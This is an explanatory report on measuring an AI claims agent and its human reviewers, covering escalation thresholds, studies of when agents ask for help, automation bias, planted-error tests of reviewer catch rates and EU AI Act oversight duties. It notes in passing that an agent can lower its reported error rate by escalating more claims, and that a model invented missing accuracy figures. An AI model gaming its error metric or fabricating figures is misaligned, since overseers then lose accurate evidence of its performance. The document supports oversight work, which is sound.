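The desk can avoid this mistake by comparing error rates within each type of claim. On simple claims, the agent's error rate is 3% and the clerks' is 2%. The desk should sort claims by facts known on arrival, such as whether there is a receipt. If "hard" meant "whatever the agent passed on", the category would change with every new version of the agent.

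An agent can lower its error rate just by passing more claims to people, so the evaluation should also report coverage, the share of all incoming claims that the agent finishes, beside the error rate. In this example, the error rate is 3% at 70% coverage.

The desk should keep every claim in its count from arrival to outcome. Suppose 20 of the 300 customers whose claims go to a clerk give up before anyone replies. Nobody has decided those claims wrongly, so they would be missing from both error rates unless the desk counted them as unresolved.

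Finally, the desk should keep sending clerks a random share of simple claims. Otherwise, its figure for their error rate on these claims will soon be out of date. A 5% share is 350 claims a month, which over six months would let the desk estimate the current rate to within about 0.6 percentage points.

### Trading coverage for fewer errors

The desk could also let the agent attempt every claim and pass on those it is unsure about. Suppose the agent states its confidence on 1,000 claims:

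| Agent's confidence | Claims | Agent would get wrong | People would get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 95% | 500 simple | 5 | 10 |
| 90% to 95% | 200 simple | 16 | 4 |
| 80% to 90% | 150 hard | 18 | 15 |
| Under 80% | 150 hard | 45 | 15 |

A human decision costs $4 (9.6 minutes at $25 an hour), and the agent's running cost is small enough to ignore. The last two columns give the total cost of errors and human decisions, first if a wrong decision costs the desk $40 and then if it costs $400.

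| Agent decides | Coverage | Agent's error rate | Total errors | Cost at $40 per error | Cost at $400 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 8.4% | 84 | $3,360 | $33,600 |
| Claims above 80% confidence | 85% | 4.6% | 54 | $2,760 | $22,200 |
| Claims above 90% | 70% | 3.0% | 51 | $3,240 | $21,600 |
| Claims above 95% | 50% | 1.0% | 39 | $3,560 | $17,600 |
| Nothing | 0% | – | 44 | $5,760 | $21,600 |

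The 70% row shows the division of work that raised errors from 44 to 51. If the agent also passes on the 200 simple claims it is less sure about, total errors fall to 39, fewer than the clerks made alone. But at $40 per error, the extra human decisions cost more than the errors they prevent, and 85% coverage is cheapest.

### Setting the threshold

The best threshold follows from the two costs, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show in *Act or Escalate?* (2026). If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, letting it decide costs (1 − *p*) × the cost of an error on average. Passing the claim on costs one human decision. The agent should therefore pass it on when

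*p* < 1 − cost of a human decision / cost of an error.

At $4 and $40, the threshold is 90%. This formula assumes that the person is always right. If people make mistakes too, passing the claim on also costs their error rate × the cost of an error, and the rule becomes

*p* < people's accuracy − cost of a human decision / cost of an error.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a similar choice, in which a weaker model can defer to a stronger one that may also be wrong.

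The clerks get 98% of simple claims and 90% of hard ones right, so the thresholds are 88% and 80%. The threshold is lower for hard claims because passing them to people prevents fewer errors. The agent is right on 92% of the simple claims in its second confidence group and 88% of the hard claims in its third, so it should keep both groups. That gives 85% coverage, which has the lowest cost in the table. At $400 per error, the thresholds rise to 97% and 89%, and the agent should keep only the 500 claims it is surest about.

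These thresholds work only if the agent's confidence is accurate. If its confidence is 10 percentage points too high, a 90% threshold lets through claims on which the agent has only an 80% chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that results get worse as this bias grows, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

Confidence must also separate right decisions from wrong ones. Suppose another agent also gets 84 of 1,000 claims wrong, but its error rate is 8.4% at every level of confidence. Passing on the 300 claims it is least sure about is no better than passing on 300 at random. Its error rate on the claims it keeps stays at 8.4%, and the desk's total falls only from 84 errors to 72. At $40 per error the agent should decide everything, at $400 it should decide nothing, and no threshold in between is cheaper. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' confidence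 has become more accurate on average without reliably separating successes from failures.

The desk should therefore group graded claims by the agent's confidence and check that error rates differ between the groups before it relies on a confidence threshold. If they don't, it can look for a better signal. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, trains a second model to estimate whether the first model's answer is right, then weighs the harm from a missed error against the cost of human review.

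Letting the agent judge whether to escalate is riskier. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to make decisions such as predicting whether a loan application would be approved, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was for each case. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this threshold. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as escalating, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%.

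The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to calculate the costs before choosing, after which it made almost no mistakes. But it depended on the accuracy figure in the prompt. When the prompt had none, the model made one up, usually too high, and chose correctly about 84% of the time. The models are old or small, so the exact numbers are dated. A desk can still avoid the problem by having a program compare the agent's confidence with the threshold. Otherwise, changing the model could change the number of escalations even if the instructions stayed the same.

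### Whether agents know when to ask

An agent may also lack a fact that only a person can supply. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice this. The researchers took 300 software and database tasks that strong models could solve and put three to five gaps in each by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about a real gap.

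The test uses two measures. *Precision* is the share of questions that concern a real gap, and *recall* is the share of gaps the agent asks about. They combine into

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that needs 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, and scores 14.5%.

The invented desk can measure escalations in the same way. With a threshold of 80% confidence, its agent passes 150 claims to people. It would have got 45 of these wrong, so precision is 30%. It would have got 84 claims wrong in all, so recall is 45 / 84 = 54%. The desk can calculate this only if it has recorded the decisions the agent would have made on the claims it passed to people.

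In spring 2026, four leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask for missing details. The GPT models rarely asked. On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59% of the gaps in the information, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Many gaps became visible only after work had begun. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it saw only the request. If an office lets its agent ask questions only at the start, the agent will probably miss most of the useful ones.

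Scores have risen quickly since then. By December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. Better models may not explain the whole rise, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores 38.3% there but scored 24% across both kinds of task in the original study. The benchmark's simulated colleague is always available and always right, unlike a clerk who has other claims to decide.

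### Handovers in real use

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), the largest study of how people supervise an agent at work, analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with the programming agent Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual actions about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes both changes to people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. Part of the difference may be that people who keep using an agent for 750 sessions trusted it more from the start.

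Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The reasons for stopping varied:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To give missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
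| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many interruptions had nothing to do with a mistake, so an office shouldn't count every interruption as an error. It could prevent some of them by giving the agent the right access beforehand, and others by making clearer requests.

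Claude itself classified the reasons, and the study doesn't show whether it stopped at the right moments. The figures also describe an older default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated check now approves or blocks individual actions on several subscription plans. Users had been approving 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed.

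The best evidence on customer service is Alibaba's 2024 trial. Wang and colleagues grouped the agent's 11,069 chats by how the agent's part in them ended, and compared each chat with a similar one that a person handled throughout.

| Route | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back within a week | Rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
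| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| The supervising worker stepped in | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| No handover | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

(Wang and colleagues report a 64.6% reduction in length for chats without a handover, because they read a change in the logarithm directly as a percentage. That is nearly right for small changes but not for large ones, so the table gives converted figures.)

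The agent finished 35% of these chats alone, but they came from the 6% of all chats that Alibaba considered suitable for it. It therefore finished only about 2% of all chats alone.

Workers could rescue a chat when the agent had met a technical limit, though it took longer. They did much worse when they took over after the software had detected frustration, which usually happened late in the chat. The matching can't show how much of the drop in ratings the agent caused, but workers also made less effort in these chats. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical handover, and were less likely to take the initiative. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less when a chat seems beyond rescue. The results suggest that early handovers work better, so an office should record how long customers wait for a person after they first show frustration.

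### Losing practice on simple cases

If the agent handles all the simple claims, clerks will get no practice with them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who see only unusual cases lose the familiarity with routine work that they need to handle those cases well. It suggests giving people some tasks that an agent could do.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI points out possible growths to the doctor. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths called adenomas 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections. The patients differed between the two periods, the study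 did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill among 13 Norwegian doctors over 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. But the confidence interval allows a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss close to the one in Poland. Both studies are an imperfect guide to a refund desk, because the doctors kept doing examinations throughout, whereas the clerks would stop deciding simple claims altogether.

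New staff may be at greater risk, since they have not yet learned the work. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, cite an experiment in which school students solved more problems with an unrestricted AI tutor but, after losing access, scored below classmates who had never used it. In Singh and colleagues' mathematical model, a firm that needs people as a backup should keep its least skilled workers most involved, because they have the most to learn, though this advice can reverse if workers choose employers by the skills a job teaches. The remedies they list include requiring staff to handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI, and having them commit to a judgement before they consult it.

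At the invented desk, the random 5% of simple claims leaves each clerk about 35 a month to practise on, down from 700. Nobody knows whether that is enough, but grading those claims can show whether it is. If the clerks' error rate on them rose from 2% to 4%, graders would find about 84 errors in six months instead of 42, far more than chance would explain.

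## Checking the human reviewers

People grade the agent's test cases, review samples of its live work and take over its difficult claims. They miss some errors, so the error rates they report are usually too low. The desk has to measure the reviewers' own error rate before it can correct for it.

Suppose reviewers at the invented refund desk check 2,000 of the agent's decisions and find 60 wrong, or 3.0%. A second person confirms that all 60 really are errors. To test the reviewers, a supervisor had also mixed in 50 decisions with known errors, and the reviewers caught 35 of these. Their catch rate is 35 / 50 = 70%, so

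true errors = errors found / catch rate = 60 / 0.70 ≈ 86,

which is 4.3% of the 2,000 decisions. This is the correction for an automated grader again, simplified because the second person has removed the false flags.

Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the reviewers' catch rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%, so the true number of errors is likely between 74 and 107, an error rate of 3.7% to 5.3%.

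### Planting errors that resemble real ones

The correction works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the agent's own. Suppose the 50 planted errors were 30 wrong amounts, of which reviewers caught 27, and 20 skipped identity checks, of which they caught 8. The catch rates are 90% and 40%. If the 60 real errors they found were 36 wrong amounts and 24 skipped checks, the better estimate is

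36 / 0.90 + 24 / 0.40 = 40 + 60 = 100 errors,

or 5.0%. The overall catch rate of 70% was too high for the agent's real mix of errors.

Missing information is particularly easy to overlook. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. All of them missed the same seven errors, each of which Litvak had made by deleting something from a paper. A human clerk could just as easily overlook a check that is missing from a file. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, so 71% is not an estimate of the share of real errors the best system would find.

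The desk can copy its planted errors from mistakes the agent has made. Complaints and reversals would mostly supply errors that are easy to notice, so the desk should add some found when a clerk redid claims from the original documents. A planted error should also leave no accidental clue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of people reviewing AI plans for writing tasks, put errors into the plans but avoided creating mismatches between a plan and its draft, so that participants had to judge the plan itself.

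Planted errors must never reach a customer, so the payment system has to block them even when the reviewer approves them. Reviewers should know that the desk plants errors, but not which claims contain them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. A single miss is weak evidence, though, because a reviewer who catches 70% of planted errors still misses three in ten. Even over ten planted errors, such a reviewer has about a 5% chance of catching four or fewer. In a team of ten equally good reviewers, there is nearly a 40% chance that at least one will do that badly by luck.

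### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can lead people to accept a wrong answer, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The concern predates AI agents. In *Ironies of automation* (1983), cited in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people to watch for the unexpected while weakening the skill they need to do it.

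A study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a large effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
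|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the figures don't measure how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

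*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among pathologists. They estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, saw an AI estimate and could then revise their own. In 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. The study reports automation bias of about 7% (38 / 560). But the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong, so the rate among pathologists who were right and received wrong advice must be higher.

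Earlier studies also had mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports nine that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants for tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. Experts doing tasks similar to their usual work showed much weaker bias or none. The mammogram study is an important exception.

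### When reviewers miss more

Workload is one reason. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites evidence that people check less when they are busy, and rely more on AI for harder tasks, even where it is less accurate. Time pressure didn't make the pathologists accept wrong advice more often, but it made their estimates further off when they did accept it.

The effort needed to check matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) limited how many lines of the original statement an AI reviewer of company accounts could look up. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with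 nine. Those numbers don't apply to people, but a clerk who has time to open only one of three documents faces a similar limit.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on human attention and notes that people also detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. Reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of errors when an agent improves. Suppose the agent's true error rate falls from 6% to 3% of claims, and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to 60% because errors are now rare. The errors they find fall from 4.8% to 1.8% of claims, so the error rate appears to have dropped by nearly two thirds. But the errors they miss stay at 1.2% of claims, so customers are no better off.

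In the invented test, the 50 planted errors among 2,050 decisions raised the true error rate from 4.3% to 6.6%, which may have kept reviewers more alert than usual. The desk can reduce this distortion by planting a few errors every week instead of many in one test.

Reviewers may miss errors in fluent writing because a confident letter can seem more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises this concern but found no study that tested it directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that having the AI explain its answers does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice.

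Reviewers may also catch fewer errors if they see the agent's answer before forming their own. The pathologists, who had to commit to an estimate first, seldom reversed their judgment, while the radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that the order was responsible. The desk could easily test this by having clerks decide a random half of the review sample before they see the agent's decision, then comparing the share of planted errors caught in each half.

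A reviewer's effort and confidence don't show whether the review is good. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers treat passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. A desk that records only how long reviewers spend on each claim could similarly mistake time spent for a good review.

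### Double review

Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 1 − 0.3² = 91% if their misses were independent. If they missed exactly the same errors, the second would catch no additional ones. Litvak's AI reviewers were between these extremes. Together they caught 93 of the 100 errors, while the best one alone caught 71.

Double review also gives a way to estimate the catch rate without planting anything. Suppose two clerks independently review the same claims. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 36, and 24 errors are on both lists. The first clerk caught 24 of the second's 36 errors, or two thirds, so the first clerk's 40 errors are probably about two thirds of the total:

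total errors ≈ 40 × 36 / 24 = 60.

The clerks found 52 different errors between them, and they probably both missed about eight more. That estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find. Errors like Litvak's seven omissions would never appear on either list, so the desk still needs planted errors.

The two reviews are independent only if the second reviewer doesn't see the first one's verdict. Reviewing a case twice doubles the review time, so the desk might do it only for large refunds and a small random sample of the rest.

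### Blind review

In a *blind review*, the reviewer does not know whether a person or an agent did the work. Blinding matters most when the desk compares the two, because knowing which is which can bias the reviewer for or against the agent. Automation bias would make a reviewer too lenient towards the agent, but some people are harsher on AI. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators read identical passages from German theses and preferred those labelled as human work, even when the label was false. Without labels, the evaluators struggled to tell AI writing from human writing and often rated the two about equally.

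Even with blind reviewers, the desk needs to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch separately for the agent's work and the clerks' work, as it does with an automated grader. It can do this by planting typical agent errors in the agent's decisions and typical clerk errors in the clerks' decisions.

### Calling the agent an employee

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether managers check AI work less carefully when their company calls the AI an employee. The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their company listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. They then gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents with built-in errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but the researchers told one group that an AI tool had drafted them, another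 that they were drafted by an AI employee called ALEX-3, and a third that they were drafted by a human employee called Alex. The analysis covered 813 managers.

Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference to any main result. Those who believed a tool had written the documents caught only 41% of the errors, and about 30% of what they flagged was not an error.

The label did matter among managers whose companies already had AI agents on their charts:

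| Managers with AI agents on the company's chart | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another review when a needless request cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility they took themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | 27% |

In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass gives a manager's example of the shift in responsibility. The manager's company calls its agent Kevin, and when something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

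News reports have made the result seem more general than it is. BCG, where several of the researchers work, states in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was "framed as an employee", without limiting this to companies that already list agents on their organization charts. If managers from those companies made up 23% of the experiment, as they did of the survey, only about 60 of them saw each label. In their March draft, which they call preliminary, Wiles and colleagues report a 16% fall in a score that combines errors caught with false flags. The share of errors caught fell by about 19%.

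*The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Wiles's description of the extra requests for review as "kicking it down the road". But passing on work you have checked badly is sensible if the next person checks it properly. The experiment paid managers for asking if they had caught fewer than half the errors, as most had, and penalised them for asking if they had caught more. In the group that reviewed less well, the AI employee label made managers about 17 points more likely to choose correctly whether to ask.

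Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. Wiles and colleagues add that companies should set minimum standards for reviewing important work, so that asking for a second review doesn't replace the first. At the refund desk, this would mean naming one supervisor for the agent and recording who approved each claim.

### How much deployed agents depend on people

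Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed people working on 86 agents in live or pilot use. Human evaluation was the most common way to check the agents' work:

| Method | Share that used it |
|---|---|
| Human evaluation | 74% |
| Evaluation by a language model | 52% |
| Fixed rules | 42% |

The study describes 74% of respondents as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but they could select several methods, so the answers show only that they used it. Only 31 people answered the question, so even with a random sample the margin of error would run from about 57% to 86%. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through their own networks and through events for people who build agents. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice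 is.

Every interviewed team that used a model as a grader also used people. On some of these teams, the model sent low-confidence answers to experts, who also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Of the surveyed agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

The survey ran in 2025, and agents now work for much longer without help. It did not measure how many errors the human reviewers caught. For most of the agents in the survey, what people knew about how well the agent worked depended largely on how good its reviewers were.

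### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring and some safety components of regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would usually count as high-risk, but an agent on an ordinary refund desk probably would not.

Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that supply the systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording. A supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

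- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

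Article 26 applies to *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system in use. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. They must normally keep the system's logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system at work.

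These duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

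Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. A company could teach its reviewers about automation bias, give them a stop button and still not know whether they catch 30% of errors or 90%. A planted-error test would give it much better evidence of whether its oversight is effective.

### Whether human review works as a safeguard

*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, offers some evidence for human review. It tested AMIE, a medical language model, with general cardiologists, who reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of its responses. They usually caught these details, but the 6.5% depends on what they noticed, so it could be too low. Still, cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall and produced assessments that evaluators preferred, which is what a safeguard is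 supposed to achieve. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also cites a study in which real users and agents did better together.

The mammogram study, the hidden defects in code and the managers who missed more than half the errors show that a human reviewer's approval is poor evidence that work is correct. Review can still be useful, since catching even 41% of errors is better than catching none, provided that reviewers don't spoil too much good work.

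Reviewers can also fail to correct errors that an AI has rightly flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system in which AI flags possible errors in American food benefits and people correct them. In the simulation, 21 jurisdictions reached their target when reviewers corrected every real error that the AI flagged, but only 17 did when reviewers corrected 60% of them. Cutting the AI's detection rate from 100% to 60% had the same effect.

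Both sides' evidence fits a simple condition. Review reduces errors only if

error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × share of correct decisions that reviewers spoil.

At the hypothetical claims desk, the agent gets 300 of 10,000 claims wrong. Reviewers who catch 70% of these errors correct 210 of them. If they also change 1% of the 9,700 correct decisions to wrong ones, they add 97 errors, and the total falls from 300 to 187. If they change 3%, they add 291 errors, and the total rises to 381. Review breaks even when reviewers wrongly change about 2.2% of the correct decisions.

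That point moves as the agent improves. If the agent makes only 100 errors, the same reviewers would correct 70 and, at a 1% spoiling rate, add 99. Checking every claim would then make the results worse, so the desk should review only the kinds of claim on which its reviewers still correct more errors than they cause. It therefore needs to know both how many errors reviewers catch and how often they overturn correct decisions. It can find this out by having a third person check a sample of the decisions the reviewers changed.
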